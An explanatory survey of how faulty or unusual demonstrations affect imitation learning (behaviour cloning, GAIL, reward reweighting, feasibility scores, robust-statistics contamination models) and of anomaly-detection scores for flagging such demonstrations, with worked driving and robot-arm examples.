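# Anomalous demonstrations in imitation learning: detection, thresholds and reward adjustment

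## How learning from demonstrations works

Imitation learning trains a system, such as a robot arm or a language model, to act by copying recorded examples of behaviour. People use it when they can show what they want more easily than they can score it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that the desired behaviour is often easy to describe in words but hard to capture in a hand-written scoring formula.

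The examples come from an "expert", often a person who steers the robot with a joystick while software logs everything, but sometimes a scripted controller or an already trained program. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and make jerky movements. The learner copies these flaws too. How much harm an odd example does, and what anyone can do about it, depends on how the learning method turns recordings into behaviour.

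### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the system is in some state s, such as the joint angles of an arm plus a camera image. It takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end, and a demonstration is usually one trajectory recorded for a learner to copy. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state and is now nearly always a neural network. A rollout is a trajectory produced by the learner's own policy.

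A reward is a number that scores a single step. The return adds the rewards up over a trajectory, usually shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to search by trial and error for a policy with a high average return. Imitation learning has to work without rewards, because demonstrations normally record only states and actions.

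Many methods begin by splitting the trajectories into state-action pairs, so a hundred demonstrations of 200 steps each become 20,000 pairs. Training treats each pair as an independent example, as Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) describe in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*. The training objective then no longer depends on which demonstrator a pair came from.

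### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the action that the demonstrator took. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write the quantity to minimise as the average negative log-likelihood of the N recorded pairs:

loss(π) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

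The loss for a pair is about 0.1 if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters, batch by batch, to lower the average loss. Every pair has the same weight, 1/N, and the learner doesn't need to act in the world while it trains.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on example answers is behaviour cloning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the formula above, the average of −log π(a|s) over the tokens of the example answers. A demonstration here is one prompt with its example answer. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, call cloning on curated data the predominant form of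 language-model fine-tuning. They also point out that a language model's choice of token determines the next state, whereas a robot's action can have unpredictable results.

### How three odd demonstrations enter a policy

Take a state that 100 demonstrations pass through. In 97 of them the demonstrator takes the right action, and in 3 the wrong one. Let q be the probability that the policy gives to the wrong action. This state's contribution to the loss is proportional to

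−0.97 log(1 − q) − 0.03 log q

Setting q to zero would be the sensible thing to do, but log q then runs off to minus infinity and the loss becomes infinite. The minimum lies where 0.97/(1 − q) = 0.03/q, which gives q = 0.03. So the cloned policy takes the wrong action 3% of the time. Rajaraman and colleagues state the general version: under log loss, in a problem small enough to tabulate, the learner plays each action exactly as often as the demonstrators did in that state. (A neural network only approximates this, since it shares parameters between similar states.)

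The policy samples a new action at every step. If it has a 3% chance of error at each of 100 steps, the probability of no error is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so it errs at least once with a probability of about 95%. Suppose the same three of the 100 demonstrators were wrong at every step, and their errors never led them to states the others did not visit. Then 97 demonstrations contain no errors, but about 95 in 100 rollouts still contain at least one. This happens because training splits the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs, so the policy mixes the actions of all 100 demonstrators at every step and cannot follow one demonstrator throughout.

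The damage from a mistake depends on whether the policy can recover. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse the pessimistic case, in which the learner never recovers from its first error. That error falls at step t with probability 0.03 × 0.97ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils every step from t to the end, so a 100-step episode has about 69 spoiled steps on average. Errors do less damage in many real tasks. Recovery can fail because a wrong action can take the learner outside the support of the data (the region of states and actions that the demonstrations cover), where it has no examples to follow. In the tabular case, according to *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022), a cloned policy in an unvisited state picks among all actions with equal probability.

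The 3% figure also assumes that the policy samples its actions. A policy that always takes its most probable action would never err in this state, because the 97 outnumber the 3. *Transcendence* (2024) gives evidence that favoring the most probable actions can matter a good deal. A network trained on chess games by players below a chosen rating played better than the best of them, but only when it sampled at "low temperature", which concentrates probability on the most likely moves. So the rule of thumb in *What Broke & Why* (2026), that an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator, is too strong as a general statement. However, always taking the most probable action would also eliminate a correct action that only 3 demonstrators in 100 take, and it would select the wrong action in a state that only faulty demonstrations reach, because most demonstrations there take the wrong action.

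Anomalous demonstrations affect continuous actions, such as steering angles, differently. Designers often train the policy to output a single action that minimises the squared distance from the demonstrated actions, which makes it learn their mean. If 97 demonstrators steer at 0° and 3 steer at 30°, the policy always steers at 0.9°. It never swerves by 30°, but every rollout is slightly off wherever the anomalous demonstrations influenced the policy. The error has no upper limit, so if a sensor fault logs those three angles as 3,000°, the policy aims for 90°.

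The mean of several demonstrations can be a poor guide even when none of them contains a mistake. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with quite different joint positions. Averaging two good solutions can give joint angles that match neither.

Experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. Liu, Tang and their co-authors used cloning to train a policy for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and corrupted a growing share of the training examples, up to 20%. The plain cloned policy performed drastically worse as that share rose.

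### Learning a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of each step, such as speed or distance from the kerb. The method looks for weights under which the trained policy's average feature totals match those of the demonstrations.

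Anomalous demonstrations affect the learner's target because they are included in that average. If the driver runs one red light in each of 3 out of 100 demonstrations, the target is 0.03 red lights per drive, ignoring discounting. A reward that led the learner to never run a red light would miss that target.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one, so any practical method needs a further criterion for choosing among candidate rewards. The inference also takes a lot of computation. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each update of the reward requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

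Adversarial imitation avoids most of that expense. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the original algorithm, known as GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator D, which looks at a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, near 1 if the pair seems to come from the learner and near 0 if it seems to come from the demonstrations. Training repeats three steps:

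1. Run the current policy and collect its state-action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator to separate those pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s,a) as the reward.

Formally, the discriminator tries to maximise, and the policy to minimise,

E_learner[log D(s,a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where E denotes an average over the learner's pairs or the demonstrated pairs, and H(π) measures how random the policy is, with λ setting how much that counts. Some later work swaps the labels so that D is high for the expert, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) does, and the reward formula then has to change as well.

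Let p(x) be how often a pair x occurs in the demonstrations and q(x) how often it currently occurs in the learner's rollouts. The best possible discriminator outputs D(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which makes the reward log(1 + p(x)/q(x)). Suppose a faulty pair makes up 3% of the demonstrated pairs. When the learner produces it only 1% of the time, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. At 3% the reward is 0.69, and at 9% it is 0.29. The reward for the fault is therefore highest when the learner produces it less often than it appears in the demonstrations, and falls as the learner produces it more often. In *PN-GAIL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) likewise object that the plain algorithm gives all demonstrations equal weight, so poor demonstrations yield a poor policy.

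Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL matched the expert on the hardest task, moving a humanoid body, with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on a simple reaching task. But they generated all the demonstrations with well-trained policies, so the results don't show how well GAIL works with faulty ones. GAIL also needs many rollouts during training, which is fine in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real machine.

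### Three ways to adjust a reward that is not there

Since demonstrations usually carry no reward, "adjusting the reward" of a suspicious one is an odd phrase. It can mean three quite different operations.

The mildest option is to change the demonstration's weight in the loss. Behaviour cloning then minimises −Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), with a separate weight wᵢ for each pair. If the three wrong demonstrations in the earlier example have a weight of 0.1 and the others stay at 1, the policy takes the wrong action 0.3/97.3 of the time, or about 0.3%, and the chance of at least one error in 100 steps falls from 95% to about 27%. Setting a weight to zero is the same as deleting the example.

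A second meaning applies when the method learns a reward function. The designer reduces a demonstration's influence on that function, for example by giving it a lower weight in the discriminator's objective. With the same weight of 0.1, the reward for the faulty pair would fall from 1.39 to about 0.27. This has a wider effect than in cloning because the learner receives the reward for whatever it does in its own rollouts, so the change also affects behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

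The third and most literal approach is to attach a numerical label to each step of the recording and give the labelled data to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each label contributes to the return, so it also affects the steps before it. With γ = 0.99, a label of −1 fifty steps into a demonstration lowers the return counted from the start by about 0.6. That is reasonable if the early steps led to the fault, but if the demonstrator did everything right before slipping, it penalises good steps.

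Weights and labels overlap more than this suggests. Qin and Springenberg start from the reinforcement learning objective, the expected return J of the policy being trained. They rewrite it as an average over recorded trajectories τ from some reference source, with P(τ) the probability of τ under the policy and P_ref(τ) its probability under the source:

J = E_ref[ (P(τ)/P_ref(τ)) · R(τ) ]

Because x ≥ 1 + log x for any positive x, J is at least E_ref[R(τ) log P(τ)] plus a constant, provided no return is negative. If R is 1 for the trajectories a curator keeps and 0 for those thrown out, the expectation becomes the behaviour cloning objective on the kept data. Filtering a dataset and then cloning it is therefore reinforcement learning on 0/1 labels, except that it maximises a lower bound on J, which loosens as the policy moves away from the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats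 ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of +1.

This equivalence does not hold for negative labels. An example with zero weight has no effect on the policy, while a negative label pushes the policy away from the example's action. The designer may want this, but it is hard to control. When R is negative, R log P grows without limit as P approaches zero, so training can keep improving its objective by making the bad trajectory less and less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that negative trajectories can make a language model fail catastrophically, and describes removing them from the data as a simple remedy.

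## What makes a demonstration anomalous

Anyone who wants to delete, down-weight or relabel bad demonstrations has to know which ones are bad, but software can most easily identify which ones are unusual. Calling a demonstration "anomalous" conflates how common it is with whether the learner should copy it.

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, points out that the scores used to clean up demonstration data are judged by how well they pick out unusual-looking demonstrations, but their users want to find the ones that harm the policy. Other work treats unusual and harmful demonstrations as the same thing. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) defines normal behaviour by expert demonstrations and counts corrupted or irrelevant parts as anomalies, so it has no category for expert behaviour that is rare but correct.

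Driving offers an example of each combination:

| | The learner should copy it | The learner should not copy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Keeping to the lane at a steady speed | Rolling through stop signs, where most local drivers do it |
| **Rare** | Swerving around a child who runs into the road | Drifting over the centre line while reaching for a phone |

Demonstrations in the bottom row are anomalous, and those in the right-hand column are faulty. A detector of unusual behaviour flags the whole bottom row, including the swerve, which is rare but legitimate, and misses the widespread bad habit. For example, in a town where nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, it would flag the few drivers who stop.

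Suppose that of 1,000 recorded drives, 950 are ordinary and sound, 30 are faulty, and 20 include a correct emergency swerve. The contamination rate ε (the fraction of the data that is faulty) is 3%, but 5% of the drives are unusual. A detector that finds every unusual drive and nothing else flags 50, including the 20 with correct swerves, which are worth keeping. The example leaves out widespread bad habits, which would be harder to detect.

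Real driving logs are similarly unbalanced. According to *RedLight-VLA* (2026), most frames show smooth lane keeping at nearly constant speed, and data are scarcest at junctions with traffic lights, where mistakes are most serious.

### Where faulty demonstrations come from

An honest error is an action that a competent demonstrator would take back on reflection. Liu and colleagues point out that experts make such errors both by accident and because some situations are hard, as in medical diagnosis. In recording corruption, the behaviour was fine, but the log shows something the demonstrator never did, for instance because a sensor glitched.

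A less skilled demonstrator is a different problem, because the recorded actions are that person's best and the same mistakes recur. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) cites earlier work in which operator skill explained a large share of the differences in policy performance between datasets. Demonstrators may not know that they are demonstrating. The method in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) learns from whatever cars are nearby and assumes that all of them are worth learning from, though the paper notes that some may drive unsafely.

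Sabotage means someone alters the data to make the policy misbehave. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who gets a car to accelerate at a red light.

The source of a fault matters partly because only some faults average out across demonstrations. Bedi simulated a robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal, and corrupted 40% of the demonstrations. Disturbances such as tremor, noise and truncated recordings cut the cloned policy's success rate from 72% to 55%. Opening the gripper too early, during the carry, cut it from 63% to 36%. Bedi argues that tremor pushes the arm in all directions and mostly cancels out over many demonstrations, whereas an early release teaches the same wrong action in the same part of the task. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only three training runs, but the explanation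 fits how cloning works.

### Motions the learner cannot perform

A flawless demonstration can still be wrong for a particular learner. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes a seven-jointed robot arm that puts a book on a shelf, sometimes reaching over the books already there and sometimes around them. An arm with three joints can only reach over the books, so it may hit them if it follows a path around them as closely as it can.

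Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, define the problem exactly. A transition from state s to state s′ is feasible if the learner has at least one action a with p(s′ | s, a) > 0, meaning an action that could take it from s to s′. Because nearly feasible demonstrations can still be useful, they turn this into a graded score. They first train an inverse dynamics model, a network that guesses which action leads from one state to the next, on random movements of the learner's own body. The learner then starts where the demonstration starts and tries to reproduce it with the guessed actions. If F is the average distance between the demonstrated states and the states the learner reaches, the feasibility score is

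w = (d_max − F) / (d_max − d_min)

with w capped at 1 when F is below d_min and at 0 when F is above d_max. The two cut-offs allow for errors in the inverse model, which build up along a trajectory.

Cao and Sadigh multiply this score by a second one for how good the demonstration is. In three of their five test tasks, only 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations came from an optimal policy on the learner's own body. Another 495 came from a half-trained policy and 495 from a different body. The combined score still led to clearly better policies than the existing methods they tried, but it required the total return of every demonstration, which the recordings don't include.

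Inverse dynamics models are hard to train well, so Cao, Hao and their co-authors avoid them. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that follows the demonstrations as closely as the learner's body allows, then convert the remaining distance into a weight. They usually scale the weights so that the demonstration the policy follows most closely gets 1. The weights are therefore relative, and in a dataset with no feasible demonstrations, the least bad one would still get full weight.

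Some demonstrations from a different body are still feasible for the learner. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022) separates "cross-domain" demonstrations, which have a counterpart in the learner's own movements, from infeasible ones, which don't.

The problem has become more pressing as people record demonstrations with hand-held grippers and no robot, since a human hand can easily move faster than a robot can follow. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) address this during recording, noting that discarding infeasible demonstrations afterwards leaves less data to learn from. Their gripper's handle vibrates when a motion exceeds the robot's limits, and a colour-coded replay shows which parts the robot could not reproduce. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, imitation performance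 was more than 3.2 times what it was without the feedback.

It is easy to mistake an unfamiliar motion for an infeasible one. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) judges feasibility by what the robot has already done during training. A network learns to reconstruct the robot's own transitions, and a demonstrated transition gets a low score if the network reconstructs it badly. In a simple simulated task with a known speed limit, feasible demonstrations scored 0.14 on average after 100 rounds of training and 0.92 after 3,000. Over the same period, infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14, the same average that feasible ones had after 100 rounds.

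With this method, a real four-legged robot picked up an object in 70–80% of trials, compared with 10–30% for two other methods. The method doesn't account for obstacles or terrain, which also affect what a robot can do.

Whether a demonstration is faulty therefore depends on the learner. If a loaded delivery van is to learn from the 1,000 drives, a drive in which a sports car corners well counts as faulty.

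### Odd steps, odd contexts and odd sequences

A demonstration can be unusual at several scales. A logged steering angle of 3,000° is wrong in any situation. Hard braking is common but strange on an empty motorway, so the anomaly lies in the combination of action and state. When a driver circles the same block four times, the sequence is strange even if nothing is odd at any single moment.

Bedi's early-release fault is an anomaly of context. Every demonstration includes opening the gripper, which is wrong only in the middle of the carry. A detector that used only summaries of the actions scored 0.54 at finding these faulty demonstrations, and one that also used the states scored 0.86. (The score is the probability that the detector rates a random clean demonstration above a random faulty one, so 0.5 is chance.) Bedi chose this fault because it hardly shows in the action statistics, so the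 low score is partly a result of that choice. Still, the same action-only detector scored 0.97 on tremor and the other disturbances, so testing it only on those would have missed its weakness on early release.

How rare an anomaly is also depends on the scale. Suppose each of the 1,000 drives lasts ten minutes and the log takes ten readings a second, which makes 6,000 steps per drive. If 20 of the drives each contain one three-second emergency swerve, which takes up 30 steps, then swerves occur in 2% of the drives but make up only 0.01% of the six million steps. A detector that averages over a whole drive could miss a swerve, because the other 99.5% of the drive is ordinary.

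Sometimes the context is missing from the record. If the log doesn't show a child in the road, for example, a correct swerve looks like one made for no reason. Human drivers act on things that the learner's sensors don't pick up, which *IGDrivSim* (2024) calls the imitation gap. When its experiments restricted what a simulated car could observe, behaviour cloning from human driving struggled to produce good behaviour.

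### Formal models of bad data

Statisticians have several standard descriptions of bad data, and the guarantees of a robust estimator hold only under the description it was built for. The oldest is Huber's contamination model, from 1964. Each example comes from the good distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution Z with probability ε:

data ~ (1 − ε)P + εZ

In Huber's model, the distribution of bad examples, Z, can be anything. The number of bad examples is random, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, and equals εN only on average. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.03, there would be about 30 faulty drives, give or take about five. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that an adversary in this model can only add points, so the good data stay intact.

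Liu and colleagues adopt a stronger model, in which an adversary can choose any fraction ε < 1/2 of the recorded state-action pairs and change them to anything. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that an adversary who can replace examples can do anything that one who can only add or only delete them can. If the model is applied to whole drives, an adversary who could change 3% of them could replace all 20 emergency swerves with ordinary driving, making the swerves impossible to recover from the remaining data, and still have ten drives left to change.

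Liu and colleagues count state-action pairs rather than drives. If the adversary spreads the bad 3 per cent of pairs evenly, each of the 1,000 drives would contain 180 bad steps, or 18 seconds of bad driving. A filter that accepts or rejects whole drives would then have no clean ones to accept.

It seems to matter less whether the adversary sees the data before choosing what to corrupt. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that adversaries who see the data first are equivalent to those who commit in advance, whether they add, delete or replace data. However, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between the two in one statistical problem.

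A mixture of demonstrators needs no adversary. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, write the distribution of demonstrator i's state-action pairs as

ρᵢ = αᵢ ρ_good + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_bad

where αᵢ is the unknown share of that person's pairs that come from the optimal policy. Good behaviour doesn't have to be in the majority, and in one of their tests αᵢ ran from only 0.05 to 0.15. The price is a strong assumption about the mistakes. Everyone draws them from the same ρ_bad, so a nervous beginner and a reckless veteran make the same errors at different rates.

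*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) defines an "adversarial demonstration" as any demonstration that does not follow the policy, or one of the policies, that the task's expert considers optimal. The definition covers faulty demonstrations, whether or not they are malicious or rare, and it works only if there is an expert to consult.

Their experiments also show that the type of fault matters a great deal. Their method recognised random demonstrations even when these outnumbered the correct ones, because randomness is detectable. On two standard control tasks, though, every method they tried behaved more or less randomly once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones.

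Huber's formula allows rare legitimate behaviour to go in either P or Z. For the same 1,000 drives, putting the 20 swerves in P gives ε = 0.03, while putting them in Z with the faulty drives gives ε = 0.05.

### Why frequency cannot settle correctness

That ambiguity is an example of a more general problem. Suppose 100 drivers pass a certain bend, and the logs record only each car's position, speed and steering. Ninety-seven stay in their lane and three swerve. The three may have noticed a deep pothole that the others missed, or the road may have been clear and the three were looking at their phones. The logs would be identical in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether the swerves were mistakes.

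A deterministic detector that uses only the logs must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. A randomized detector that flags the swerves with probability f is wrong with probability f in the pothole world and 1 − f in the phone world, so its error probability is at least one half in one of them. Recording more drivers doesn't help if the extra logs would also be the same in both worlds.

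Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result about inferring what people want. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to the negative of that reward. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a driver who wants to arrive safely and is good at it acts just like one who wants to crash but always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

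They show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the original. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply these. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) adds that someone who knows both a person's behaviour and how that person is irrational can deduce the person's preferences.

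The argument assumes that the two worlds produce the same data, but in practice there is often other evidence, such as the laws of physics. If a log shows a car moving 40 metres in a tenth of a second, the record is wrong in either world. But physics can only rule demonstrations out. A needless swerve gets the same feasibility score as a life-saving one because both are equally possible for the car.

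If the logs also record damage, it may be possible to tell the pothole world from the phone world. But outcomes are a noisy guide, because most needless swerves on a quiet road end well and a correct emergency swerve can end with a scraped door. Bedi notes that automatic success checks make mistakes too. Outcomes are also hard to compare fairly. Cao and Sadigh found that ranking demonstrations by raw return favours those that begin close to the goal, so they compare each one with the best feasible demonstration from a similar starting point. The fair comparison for an emergency swerve is with other drives that met an obstacle, and there are only 20 of those. Judging drives by whether they arrive undamaged requires a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

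Knowing who gave each demonstration can help a great deal when demonstrators differ in skill. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, and use it to work out which pairs are good. When the demonstrators' shares of good behaviour ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the initial version of their model classified at least 99.9% of pairs correctly. When all the shares lay between 0.05 and 0.15, only 43–79% of the pairs it labelled good were good, though further training corrected most of the mistakes. Identity can also mislead when demonstrators work in different conditions. For example, if a company sends its best drivers down its worst roads, those drivers will swerve the most.

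Even with identities, the method of Pan and colleagues can swap the labels "good" and "bad", which replaces every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ. This is the two-worlds problem in a real algorithm, and they solve it with information from outside the data. They ask an expert to check five pairs, and found that a single check worked about as well. One check is enough because their model allows only one kind of good behaviour and one kind of bad. A dataset with many kinds of rare manoeuvre could need a check for each.

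One can also assume the more likely explanation and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. In the 1,000 drives, 30 of the 50 unusual ones are faulty, so a detector that flags all 50 is right 60% of the time. But one can't calculate that 60% from the recordings alone either, so somebody has to watch some of the drives and judge them.

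## Scoring how unusual a demonstration is

Watching all 1,000 of the ten-minute drives described earlier would take one person about a week without sleep, so software has to select which ones to review. The software gives each example an anomaly score, a number that increases as the example departs from what a model of normal data predicts. An example may be a single step, a stretch of steps or a whole trajectory. The designer then picks a threshold above which an example counts as anomalous.

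### Detectors for independent points

Most standard detectors take a list of points, each a fixed-length row of numbers such as a state, an action or both. The simplest score is the distance from a point to its nearest neighbours, or to the nearest of a set of typical points. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested one version on robot data. This version compresses the training observations, sorts them into 64 clusters, and scores a new observation by its distance to the nearest cluster centre.

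A raw distance penalises every point in a thinly populated region, even one that is typical of that region. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a point with its own neighbours:

1. Find the point's k nearest neighbours.
2. Estimate the density at the point, which is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to those neighbours.
3. Divide the neighbours' average density by the point's own density.

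Suppose motorway drives lie about 0.1 apart and mountain drives about 0.5 apart. A mountain drive that is 0.5 from its neighbours has a LOF of about 1, because its neighbours are just as spread out. A drive that is 0.5 from the nearest motorway drives has a LOF of about 5. (The full algorithm also smooths the distances a little.)

The choice of k strongly affects the scores of rare behaviour. If the 20 emergency swerves resemble one another and k is 10, each swerve's neighbours are other swerves, and its score stays near 1. If k is 50, at least 31 of the neighbours are other kinds of drive, and the score rises. The drawback of a small k is that it also keeps scores near 1 for a group of drivers who share the same fault.

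Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, took a different approach, which isolates anomalies directly instead of first building a profile of normal points. The algorithm takes a random sample of n points, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps cutting the pieces until each point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit, then repeats the whole procedure to build many trees. A point far from the others needs few cuts. If h(x) is the average number of cuts for point x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical point in a sample of that size, then

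score(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A point that takes 12 cuts on average scores 0.44, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

One-class methods train only on examples that the designer presumes to be normal. The one-class support vector machine, a common baseline, draws a boundary around the normal data and scores a point by how far outside it lies. Xu and colleagues adapted a neural version that uses two networks with random initial weights. They freeze one, and train the other to reproduce the frozen network's outputs on successful demonstrations. The score is the remaining disagreement:

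score(x) = ‖f_frozen(x) − f_trained(x)‖²

The frozen network's outputs are an arbitrary target, which the trained network can match where it had training examples and usually misses elsewhere.

Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network φ that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. The score is the squared error ‖φ(x) − x‖². The narrow layer can encode only common patterns, so the network rebuilds unusual inputs less accurately. However, some unusual inputs are essential. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* points out that most steps in a robot-arm task are routine travel, while the grasp takes few steps and the task fails without it.

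Xu and colleagues' own score comes from a flow model, a network that learns to carry data to Gaussian noise (random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1) along straight lines. It works like this:

1. Pair each training observation O with a random noise vector Z. Pick a point on the line between them, O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1. Train a network f to predict the direction Z − O from that point and s.
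2. For a new observation, take one full step from the start of the line: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
3. The score is the squared length ‖Ẑ‖².

The length is squared because the log-density of a Gaussian vector is −½‖Z‖² plus a constant, so longer vectors are less probable. But with a single step, the score in effect measures how badly the network extrapolates. At s = 0 the network's input contains O and no information about Z, so if the pairing is random, the best prediction uses the average Z, which is zero. That makes f(O, 0) equal to −O, and familiar observations land near zero. Suppose the training observations all lie near 5, where the network learns to output about −5. At 9, where it had no examples, it might output −6, so Ẑ is 9 − 6 = 3 and the score is 3² = 9.

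To compare nine scores, Xu and colleagues trained them on successful demonstrations and used them to catch failures in the learner's rollouts. Across 16 comparisons in simulation, the flow score was among the best three methods in 11, the frozen-network score in 10 and the cluster distance in 3. But even the best scores had a balanced accuracy of only about 76% on average. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 50%.)

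### Why trajectories are harder

Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, argue that standard detectors are poorly suited to demonstrations because they assume that points are independent and are designed for short inputs of a fixed size.

Dependence between steps can hide an anomaly. Each of the 30 readings in a three-second swerve is nearly a copy of the one before. If LOF runs on single steps with k at 20, the nearest neighbours of a reading in the middle of the swerve may all come from the same swerve. LOF may then score the reading as normal, even though the swerve happened only once. The designer can exclude neighbours from the same drive, but a standard implementation doesn't track which drive a point came from.

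Drives vary in length, and each way of handling this has a drawback. Summing a score over steps gives longer drives higher scores, while averaging dilutes short events. Cropping drives to the same length discards data, and padding them adds artificial data.

The hardest problem is detecting an ordinary action that is wrong in its context. Scoring the state and action together helps detect Bedi's early gripper release, but not the driver who keeps circling the same block. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) conclude in *OIL-AD* that a detector of bad decisions has to take earlier observations and actions into account.

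### Scores built for sequences

Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to score how unusual a demonstration is, because a learned reward describes what the demonstrator is trying to achieve over a whole trajectory. In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) assume that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward. They fit a reward network to maximize the probability of the recorded trajectories, and treat steps with a low reward as suspicious.

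Their network has ten outputs, each of which learns from a different random resample of the data. Let r̄(s,a) be the average of the ten for a given step, and let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all observations. The normality score of a step is

n(s,a) = (r̄(s,a) − m) / σ

and the score of a trajectory τ with |τ| steps is the average

N(τ) = (1/|τ|) · Σ n(s,a)

Low scores are unusual, and a score of −2 is two standard deviations below average. Dividing by σ means that the same deviation scores lower for people with regular habits. Averaging over steps makes demonstrations of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a short anomaly. If 30 of a drive's 6,000 steps score −10 and the rest score 0, N is only −0.05. The scores for individual steps are more informative, and on one recorded journey they fell along an odd detour and recovered on the way back.

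A variant of the method flags a step only if the ten outputs also roughly agree. Oh and Iyengar tested it on location recordings from ten people, with a separate reward for each person. About 10% of the test data was anomalous, mostly journeys by somebody else. The method found 84% of the anomalies (its recall), and 35% of what it flagged was anomalous (its precision). The harmonic mean of the two, F1, was 0.50, against 0.31 for the best standard detector, an autoencoder for sequences. When anomalies made up only 5% of the test data, precision fell to 18%.

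They also learned a single reward for 442 taxi drivers in Porto and defined trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalies, cropping them so that length alone wouldn't identify them. Without the agreement check, the method reached an F1 of 0.70, barely above the autoencoder's 0.68. Neither test involved many real mistakes, because another person's commute is not an error and a long taxi ride usually isn't either.

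### Action optimality and sequential association

Fitting a reward this way requires repeated rollouts, but OIL-AD, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs only recordings. It starts with a cloned policy and treats the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities as Q values, q(s,a), which estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The value of a state is then the average Q value over the policy's actions, v(s) = Σ π(a|s) q(s,a).

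Training also pushes v to rise over time in normal trajectories. Wang and colleagues prove that this is right for some tasks, including those where every step gives the same negative reward until the agent reaches its goal. If that reward is -1 and there is no discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left, so it rises by 1 at every step.
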